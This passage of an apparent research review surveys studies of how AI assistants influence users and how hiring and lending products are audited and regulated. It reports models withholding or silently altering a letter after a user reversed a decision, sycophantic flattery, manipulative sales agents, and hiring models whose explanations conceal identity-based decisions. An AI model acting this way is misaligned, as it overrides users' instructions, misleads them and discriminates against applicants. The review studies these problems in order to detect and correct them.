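The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. In the second experiment, telling people that a human had written the reply did not significantly change either rating.

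All of these figures compare a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one. No participants thought about the conflict without a chatbot, so the sycophantic replies may have made people less willing to apologise, the critical ones may have made them more willing, or both. For the same reason, the figures do not show that people would be better off asking no assistant. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The result is still useful to developers because the sycophantic chatbot in the third experiment endorsed users about as often as leading products do. A more critical assistant would therefore probably leave people readier to make peace than today's assistants do.

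The main outcome was also a stated intention. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The letters are closer to behaviour, but the researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone mended a relationship.

A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Criticism may therefore have produced part of Cheng's effect, although blame and willingness to apologise are different outcomes.

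Findings on whether people like sycophancy seem to conflict. Cheng's participants were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot than to the critical one. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. These findings are compatible if people like agreement up to roughly the level that current products provide, but dislike any more than that. In that case, companies have little commercial reason to make their models either more flattering or more critical.

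### A donation with real money

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on a moral choice with money at stake. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

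People rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. The chatbot was also more sycophantic, affirming the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. This comparison is fairer than one with Reddit, where people expect to argue. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the chatbot (£25.80), people who talked to a human adviser (£28.30) and people who received no advice (£30.40).

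Calling these donations "unchanged" slightly overstates the evidence. A rough 95% confidence interval based on the published figures runs from a fall of about £10 with the chatbot to a rise of about £1, compared with no advice, so the data do not rule out the charity losing a third of the usual donation. The average could also stay the same if the chatbot encouraged generous people to give more and others to give less. The researchers could not compare opposed groups, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, because the people without an adviser never stated a first preference.

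The chatbot's suggestions may explain why it had so little effect. When it proposed an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. Testing the model without a user would therefore have been a very poor way to predict the advice people received.

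### A shift in values that soon faded

Even a chatbot that recommends nothing can change what people consider important. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 US adults advised strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed not to recommend an action or promote any value. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

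After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values. The researchers subtracted the average rating for social values, such as tradition and care for others, from the average for personal ones, such as independence and success. Compared with the readers, people who had chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points toward personal values on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The change came mainly from values related to personal success, and people did not report caring much less about others. By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference had almost vanished.

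The three models produced similar shifts, which makes a fluke less likely. But the chat took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time with the dilemma could account for some of the effect. Both conditions also used AI, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using AI at all. Most importantly, the values are self-reported. Participants' advice reused words and ideas from their own chats, but the researchers did not score which option it favoured, so the study cannot show whether the shift changed anyone's advice. A brief shift could still matter if a person accepts the job before the shift fades.

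### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

A writing assistant can influence people without giving advice, by suggesting how to finish their sentences. The first large experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant, built on a GPT-3-generation model, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that these writers' posts leaned toward the assistant's side. The writers' answers in a survey afterward leaned the same way.

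People's attitudes also moved toward the assistant's position on more serious subjects. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Rahman and colleagues, summarising this line of research, add that most people did not notice the influence, warnings did not prevent it, and an interactive assistant changed attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

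A biased writing assistant poses a different danger from a sycophantic chatbot because it nudges all users in the same direction instead of supporting each user's own side, so it could change the average opinion of a population. Users may also find its bias harder to discount than flattery, since many people know that chatbots flatter but few have reason to expect an opinion in an autocomplete suggestion. Accepted suggestions also become part of users' own text, from which they may partly infer what they believe.

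All three experiments measured attitudes soon after the writing. They show that the effect is real, but not how long it lasts or whether it changes a vote.

### Advice over days and weeks

Most of these experiments involve short conversations, but people use assistants repeatedly. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with a sycophantic assistant were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask friends and family.

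They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. The researchers suggest that friends seemed less understanding compared with the chatbot. The difference is small, and satisfaction was not one of the study's primary outcomes. This result, too, compares only two assistants, because the group without AI completed just the first and last surveys, and the satisfaction question was in the weekly ones.

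*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested the common expectation that personalisation makes an assistant more influential over time. On five consecutive days, 992 people each talked to one of three assistants about their relationships. One assistant had no information about them, one received summaries of their earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long survey.

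With all three versions of the assistant, people felt closer to it each day, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalisation did not make closeness or perceived usefulness grow faster, and it did not lead people to accept more of the assistant's impossible suggestions in a final task about unusual uses for a household object.

On the first day, people were less willing to follow the personalised assistants than the ordinary one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant that already knows things about a new user may seem intrusive. This cannot fully explain the result, because the assistant with memory had nothing to remember yet and differed from the ordinary one only in its instructions on how to personalise. The wording of those instructions may have caused the drop.

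Personalisation did seem to affect how much people revealed. The number of personal details in their messages rose faster from day to day with the memory-based assistant. People did not describe these conversations as more intimate, so surveys alone would not have detected the effect.

After the five days, people with the ordinary or memory-based assistant also said they were less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those with the survey-based assistant did not report the same decline. Everyone used an assistant, so the study cannot separate the effect of repeated use from that of answering the same questions every day. The analysis also excluded people who dropped out, who may have liked the assistant less.

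### When an assistant overrides a change of mind

An assistant that remembers a user can also make the opposite mistake to sycophancy by holding the user to an earlier plan. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models spend ten turns helping a founder think through concerns about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 90 runs, the models wrote that email nine times, withheld it 45 times, and wrote one announcing something else, such as a delay, 36 times.

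Yang had 360 adults manage an imaginary $10,000 investment with a scripted assistant. They first wrote a letter supporting the investment, then decided to withdraw and asked for a letter cancelling it. For 60 of them, the assistant supplied a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Of the 45 who sent it, 34 later said they wanted a suspension, but 11 said they still wanted to cancel. People given the altered letter were no more likely to think the assistant had questioned their decision than people given the correct one.

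The decision had no real consequences, which may have made people careless. Their intentions were also unstable, since 43% of those who received the correct letter later said they preferred a suspension. Even so, the experiment shows that an assistant that carries out decisions can change the outcome without changing the user's mind, an influence that a survey of attitudes would miss. To detect it, an auditor should compare each finished letter or order with the user's latest instruction and include cases where the user has just reversed an earlier plan.

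## Auditing a product in use and meeting legal duties

To find out whether an assistant altered a user's letter, an auditor has to see what the finished product wrote for that user. In most of the studies described so far, the researchers did not have that access. They sent requests directly to a model, with instructions they had written themselves.

### What a product adds to a model

A company's hidden system prompt or the product's memory can change the result completely, as the system prompt did in the bookshop experiment. Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model only what it finds. If a recruiting product retrieves 200 of 5,000 résumés before the model scores any, even a perfectly fair model will never score the applicants whom the search missed. An old result may also no longer hold after an update, as when a new version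 of Gemini reversed a shopping agent's preference for one row of the page. A recruiter may also overrule the model or read only the first twenty names on its list.

Small gaps at several stages can add up to a large one. Suppose a product searches for suitable applicants, scores them and passes the best to a recruiter, and at each stage women get through at 92% of the rate for men. Each stage on its own satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.78, which fails. An auditor who tested only the model would find one of the three gaps.

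### The same questions in real accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) measured how far a product's answers can differ from those of the model inside it in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 set prompts and copied the answers into a survey. For an offline test, the researchers sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through the programming interface, where the model has no information about any user.

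Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations, on topics such as films, restaurants and university subjects. On all nine, the answers were more varied in real accounts than in the offline test. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in the offline test but only 35% of the time in real accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%. An audit that relied on the offline test would have greatly overstated how often the models favoured these companies in real use.

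The other four prompts came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. On one question about medicine, the real accounts received all four possible answers between them, a wider spread than in the offline test. The researchers had picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this does not show that users often get wrong answers about medicine.

The study provides good evidence that the product and the bare model behave differently, but weaker evidence that memory is the reason. Both products add their own system prompts, and the study had no comparison group of users with memory switched off. It also mainly compared testing methods, not groups of users, so it does not show that anyone received worse service.

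Simulated users are a cheaper substitute for real ones. The researchers simulated them by placing real conversations from a public collection, or a short profile, before each question. The profiles tended to produce the most varied recommendations, sometimes more varied than in real accounts, so an invented profile can exaggerate the effect of personalisation. For 23% of the questions in a longer, 514-question test, GPT-4o mini gave simulated users with a chat history at least one answer that had not appeared in ten offline runs. Part of that 23% is probably noise, because ten more offline runs would also have produced some new answers.

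### Four kinds of access

An auditor can query the model through its programming interface, create test accounts for invented people, analyze data that real users donate, or examine the company's own records.

| Access | What it can show | Cost | Privacy problem | How a company could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | How a model reacts to a changed name, over thousands of repeats | Low: a fee for each request | Slight, if the applications are invented | Supply a different version or different settings from the product's |
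| Test accounts | What the whole product does for an invented person | Moderate: staff time to build believable accounts | Slight for users, but recruiters or sellers may deal with people who don't exist | Recognise the accounts and treat them better |
| Donated data | What real users received | High: recruiting enough people from each group | Chats mention illness, money and other people who never agreed | Leave details out of the files that users can download |
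| Company records | Outcomes for everyone, including the human decision | High: a contract, a negotiation or a court order | Sensitive facts about people who don't know of the audit | Choose which months, customers or tests to hand over |

The first two suit a matched-application test, because the auditor controls every word. Test accounts are usually the better choice for judging a product, though a new account has no history and may behave differently from one used for years. Test accounts may also breach the company's terms of use, so an outside auditor should take legal advice first.

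Donated data contain real histories, but any two donors differ in many ways besides their group. Wang, Ho and Koyejo partly avoided this problem by having everyone paste in the same prompts. Their method was also fairly private, since participants shared only the answers and not their past chats. However, the researchers had to limit the survey to 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer ones.

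Only company records show what recruiters or loan officers did with the model's advice. They are also the easiest for the company to withhold.

### Reaching a target error with fewer requests

Requests cost money, and companies limit how many an outsider can send. With random sampling, halving the error takes four times as many requests. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number by choosing each request for the information it will add.

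The auditor uses a large pool of texts to measure how much better the model sorts texts about one group than texts about another. After requesting scores for a few texts, the auditor trains simple stand-in models to imitate those scores. Many different stand-ins will fit, so the auditor looks for the one that implies the largest gap between the groups and the one that implies the smallest. The true gap should lie between them. The auditor then requests the real model's scores for texts that will narrow this range, and repeats the process until the range is small enough.

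On a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, this method reached an error of 0.02 with 144 requests, while random sampling from each group needed 5,956. The difference was that large only when the researchers required a very precise answer. The range is reliable only if a stand-in can closely imitate the real model, and the method would fail if the company updated the model partway through the audit. The chosen texts are not a representative sample, so an auditor could not reuse them to calculate ordinary selection rates.

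### New York City's audit law

*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) explains employers' duties under Local Law 144, which the department has enforced since July 5, 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to assess candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates, and the adverse impact ratio, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool.

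The required audit need not cover age or disability, and it may omit any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could be nearly 200 people in a pool of 10,000 applicants. The requirement does not apply to software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on other companies' data, even if they hired for different jobs. The law requires no particular action if the results are bad, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

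These ratios compare real applicants, so they cannot show whether the software itself responded to race or sex. Auditors may use invented test data only when there are too few real records. The department has set no standard for test data or for statistical significance.

Few employers seem to publish audits or notices to applicants. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. An employer without a published audit may be exempt, because the law covers only tools that "substantially" assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell which employers broke the law and which were exempt.

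In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where city officials had found only one problem. The city department responsible for enforcement has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day counts separately, so thirty days of unlawful use could cost up to $44,000, which a large employer could easily afford.

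### State and European rules

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to give notice that they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves by arguing that software made the decision, Mills reports. The state's human rights commission may consider bias testing, but testing does not guarantee protection. Fuller duties to tell applicants about the software begin in October 2027.

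Employers need to check the dates on legal guidance because a law can be replaced before it takes effect, as happened in Colorado. The state's 2024 law would have required "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. In March 2026, HR Dive (2026) still expected it to take effect at the end of June, but the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Employers should read the new law instead of relying on guides to the old one.

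The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they select job applicants or judge a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect fraud. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical records and monitor the systems after release. Employers and lenders that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them, keep their logs for at least six months and tell applicants about their use. Lenders must also assess the systems' effect on people's fundamental rights before first using them.

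The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are much broader than New York's, but the maker of a hiring or credit system can certify it without an outside auditor. New York requires an independent auditor, but the audit only has to report a few ratios. Neither law guarantees an independent test of the whole product. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, so a company should check the amended text for the current date.

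### Lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits, though it does not require an outside audit. It also requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. An agent that cannot supply the true reasons therefore creates a legal problem for the lender, even if it treats every group alike.

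For most loans other than mortgages, the Act's regulation bars lenders from asking about race or sex, so an auditor often has no record of who belongs to which group. Matched applications avoid this problem, and the Act encourages them by letting a lender keep the results of such a self-test confidential if it corrects any likely violation it finds.

The law on unintentional discrimination, or disparate impact, is less settled. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the credit regulation. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

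### The Workday case

Private lawsuits can continue even when federal agencies lose interest. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He and the other plaintiffs are suing Workday rather than the employers.

On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin let most of the disputed claims against Workday go ahead, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Lin held that California's discrimination law can protect applicants who live and seek jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. A claim about Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs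 had not followed the right procedure to add it. Lin neither found that the software discriminates nor approved a class action. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools assess only qualifications.

Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that a March ruling had let applicants bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law, and that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal it immediately. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject the wider class action. A hearing is scheduled for March 9, 2027.

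Workday's arguments in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) show how hard it is to audit a product from outside. The company argues that most of the 15,000 people in the case have no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters make the decisions. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Workday also notes that plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little, since most job applications end in rejection or silence. It would be more useful to measure the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants at each kind of employer.

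Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on May 29 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs the bias tests they had asked for. The tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. Workday did have to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

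Under this order, a company can advertise that it tests for bias and still keep the results secret, so the advertisement is very weak evidence of fairness. Customers are in a much better position than plaintiffs to see the results, because they can demand access before signing a contract.

### An audit plan for one hiring product

Suppose a retailer hires for shops in New York City and Chicago. Its software searches the applications for each job, and a language model gives each application found a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters see every applicant who scores at least 70.

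The audit's **scope** should run from the application form to the interview invitation. New York City's law requires the audit to cover at least sex, race and their combinations. The auditor should add age, disability and gaps in employment, because all three feature in the Workday case and the city doesn't require audits to cover them.

The retailer's contract with its supplier should give the auditor access to a test account with the live settings and a log of every change to the model, prompt, search and cut-off. The auditor also needs a year of applications, scores and recruiters' decisions, with codes in place of names. To check that the test account matches the live product, the auditor can resubmit a few hundred old applications and compare the new scores with the originals. If they differ by more than the noise floor, either the test account doesn't match the live product or the product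 has changed since the applications were first scored.

The **test** has three parts. The auditor first uses the records to calculate how many people from each group pass each stage, which also provides the figures for New York. The auditor then sends matched applications through the ordinary form to see whether a name, a stated disability or an employment gap changes the outcome. Finally, for a few weeks, the retailer can hide the software's score on a random half of the applications recruiters see, to learn how much they rely on it.

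The **sample size** depends on the smallest gap that would matter, δ, and on the share of matched pairs that get different answers, d. If there is truly no gap, the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of ruling out one as large as δ is about

n = 8.6 × d / δ²

In Gao and colleagues' hiring study, d ranged from 2.3% for Gemma 4 31B to 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Ruling out a gap of one percentage point (δ = 0.01) would take about 2,000 pairs with Gemma and 13,000 with Llama. A pilot of a few hundred pairs gives a rough value of d. Testing people is slower and more expensive. If recruiters made different decisions within 20% of pairs, even a five-point margin would take about 700 pairs, so the auditor may have to accept a less precise answer for that stage.

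The **report** should give the model version, settings, dates, gaps between groups and confidence intervals, along with any groups left out and the number of people whose group is unknown. Software by Yashwant and colleagues automates such audits and marks each result as pass, investigate or fail. In their example with 100 candidates and five jobs, one borderline result came from the neutral résumés, which had no added identity cue. A borderline result is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of bias. The software also applies a strict threshold for researchers and a looser one for executives and lawyers. Unless the auditor commits to one threshold in advance, a company could publish only the result for the one it passed.

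New York requires an audit every year, but the retailer should retest sooner if the model, prompt, search or cut-off changes, if a new type of job is added, or if it receives a run of similar complaints. It should also rerun a fixed set of a few hundred applications every week to catch unannounced updates, and repeat the full test if more decisions change than the noise floor would explain.

### Influence that these laws leave untested

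None of these hiring and lending laws requires anyone to measure how far an assistant changes what its users buy or believe. Under them, a shop does not have to compare its customers' choices with and without its agent's persuasion, a chatbot maker does not have to test whether flattery makes users less willing to apologise, and a supplier of bargaining agents does not have to check whether some customers keep getting worse deals.

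The EU AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm, and it classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk. But an assistant can sway voters without being built to do so. The ban would probably not cover the bookshop's agents, because each shopper's loss was likely too small to count as significant harm. To detect this kind of influence, a regulator would have to require a randomised comparison with a neutral version of the product, which only the company can easily run.

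## Correcting a fault and checking the correction

A company whose agent fails an audit can change the model's input, change the model itself, or prepare the people who rely on the agent. Each remedy has worked in some tests and failed in others, so the company also has to test the correction.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore race and gender. Early studies found that this worked, but they used short, simple prompts. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on real IT résumés with changed names. One was a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another explicitly prohibited both favouring and harming historically disadvantaged groups.

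With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then kept the instructions and added the employer's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates over white ones grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash now had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap was 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and gaps reached 15 points with individual instructions. Every gap that appeared favoured Black or female candidates. Meta's careers page included phrases praising varied backgrounds, but deleting them made little difference.

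Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the identity cue changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender, so reading the reasoning would not have exposed the problem.

Part of the contrast between simple and realistic prompts may come from the test itself. With the simple prompt, the four models with downloadable weights accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, which left little room for a gap. With company details, they accepted 40% to 83%. The instructions may therefore never have worked as well as they seemed to in the simple test. The main comparisons always included an instruction, so they don't show how large the gaps would have been without one.

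*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) ran an automated search on the same dataset and again found race and gender biases, which supports the finding that the bias exists. The gender bias favoured women in five of seven models. However, Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed demographic factors openly, so models don't always fail to mention them.

Giving a model a fairer role does not reliably make its decisions fairer. When Keita and colleagues cast models as senior experts trained in fairness instead of ordinary recruiters, the salary gap in favour of men shrank for three models but grew for two. It fell from $899 to $756 with GPT-4o-mini and rose from $2,082 to $2,715 with Llama. Some runs also used different software, so the role may not explain all of these changes.

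### Editing the model's internal calculations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. The sets of numbers that a model calculates at each layer are called activations. Each set can be treated as a point in space, and some directions in that space correspond roughly to concepts such as gender. The method, called affine concept editing, has four steps:

1. Run the model on many texts that differ in an identity cue, and average the activations for each group.
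2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction that separates the groups. Rescale it so that highly variable numbers don't dominate, and set its length to 1. Call the result u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups along u.
4. As the model reads an application, move every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose texts about men average 4 along the gender direction and texts about women average 2, so the midpoint is 3. The correction moves an activation at 4.5 down by 1.5 and one at 2 up by 1, so both end at 3. Nothing changes at right angles to the gender direction. The researchers did this for race and gender in every layer of the model.

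In four models with downloadable weights, the edit typically cut the gaps to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using invented decision scenarios, so the edit's success on real résumés is good evidence that the method carries over to new material. The edit also helped when an applicant's college affiliation was the only clue to race. Without the edit, models favoured applicants affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory.

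The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also changed the models' acceptance rates. With company details in the prompt, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but removing bias cannot fully explain Gemma's 13.5-point rise. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising white applicants to the Black applicants' rate would lift the average by six points, and closing an equally large gender gap would add at most another six. The study did not measure whether the edited models still picked the best applicants.

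Other work gives reasons for caution. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to erase race from two small models, which removed about half of the bias but worked poorly when the prompt's format changed. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports experiments that switched the gender represented inside Llama-2-7B, an old model, then trained new detectors to guess the original gender. The detectors were right 78.1% of the time before any edit and 89% to 99% after edits by three simpler methods, so those edits made the original gender easier to recover. The paper's own method cut the figure to 63.3%, but it also reduced detectors' accuracy at identifying profession from 56.2% to 49.5%. Karvonen and Marks' method may not leave the same trace, because it moves the trait to a midpoint instead of reversing it.

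Neither of the 2026 papers repeats the correction in hiring, so the evidence for it rests mainly on one study of four models. That study covered only Black and white candidates and men and women. An employer also cannot edit a model that it accesses through another company's servers, so it would have to ask the developer to make the correction.

### Removing names

Deleting names, titles and pronouns prevents a model from reacting to them, but other clues remain. In Keita and colleagues' experiment, part of the salary gap came from descriptive wording, which such deletions would not have removed.

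Tan and colleagues measured how well models could infer ethnicity and gender from their nameless Singapore résumés. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more members of each group and mislabels fewer others. Models scored 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. With all extra details removed, Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.130 for ethnicity, but adding the applicant's languages raised this to about 0.97. Languages revealed almost nothing about gender, where the score rose from 0.474 with languages alone to 0.774 with activities, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

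These clues affected decisions. When models compared each résumé with a version that had no such details, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Asking for a short explanation raised the average gap to 7.2 points, though the gap shrank for some models. In a separate test where the résumés differed only in the stated language, all four models chose the version that listed Chinese most often.

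The researchers chose stereotypical details and put several on every résumé, so ordinary redacted résumés probably reveal less. Human readers also identified almost everyone's gender and ethnicity once they saw all the details, so redaction would not have hidden much from a recruiter either. An employer can safely delete hobbies for most jobs, but deleting languages would hurt applicants for a job that requires Malay. The employer should also keep identity data, which an auditor needs to compare groups, in a separate file that the agent cannot read.

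### Having a person review the recommendations

Many employers rely on a recruiter to catch hiring software's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people and 16 jobs. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. All five were men. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could control the bias.

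The table shows the results for the eight high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other, so the last column shows how often white candidates were in the majority.

| AI's bias | Share of AI recommendations favouring white candidates | Probability that participants chose more white candidates |
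|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 49.3% |
| None | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderate, for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe, for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate, against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe, against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

People corrected a little of the severe bias and essentially none of the moderate bias. A probability of 90.4% means that participants picked about 95% of the qualified white candidates and 55% of the others, which gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.58. Without recommendations, they picked about 75% of each group.

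Participants who called the recommendations poor still followed them in some conditions. For high-status jobs, recommendations severely biased against white candidates made these participants 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to shift choices about 13 points away from stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons was significant.

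The experiment probably overstates how readily a professional would follow bad advice. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, the decisions had no consequences, and the candidates were equally good, so following the AI did not mean choosing a worse candidate. Still, a recruiter with hundreds of applications may also be rushed.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports more encouraging evidence from real recruitment for 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Software suggested candidates for each job, and recruiters could check the suggestions or go straight to their own search of more than 180,000 CVs. The lists that recruiters made alone were fairer by gender than the software's lists. The fairest lists came from recruiters who checked the suggestions first and then searched for more people.

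Recruiters decided when to use the suggestions, partly based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. The jobs in the two groups therefore differed, so the comparison cannot prove that combining people and software made the lists fairer. The system also hid names and gender, and it used software that matched CVs to jobs rather than a chatbot. But recruiters at Jobindex, unlike Wilson's participants, could look beyond the software's list. Review may work better when the reviewer can find candidates the software missed.

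An employer can test its own reviewers by adding a known bias to the recommendations for some invented applications and counting how many of the bad recommendations they overturn. If they overturn few, human review gives applicants little protection.

### Teaching users how models work

Sponsorship labels did little to protect shoppers in the bookshop experiment, so some researchers have tried preparing people before they encounter a persuasive agent. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers and choose the reply that would earn a higher reward. Some examples show how a model learns to use emotional appeals.

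The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three agents built on GPT-4o. The first agent asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means, and the third recommended hotels while promoting those marked "Featured".

The tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the agents persuaded half of the people who watched the video, the odds would be 1, and a 42% cut would lower the share persuaded to 37%. In this example, the confidence interval for that share runs from 26% to 49%, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing.

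People who took the tutorial also resisted the charity more often, which suggests general resistance more than an ability to spot manipulation. In the hotel task, they rated the agent as more truthful than the video group did (6.17 versus 5.31 on a seven-point scale), although the agent often used biased information and claims of scarcity. Fan and colleagues see the higher rating as a sign of discernment, but it could equally mean that the tutorial made people too trusting of a polished sales pitch. The tutorial group also rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, but this didn't explain their resistance. No real money changed hands, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

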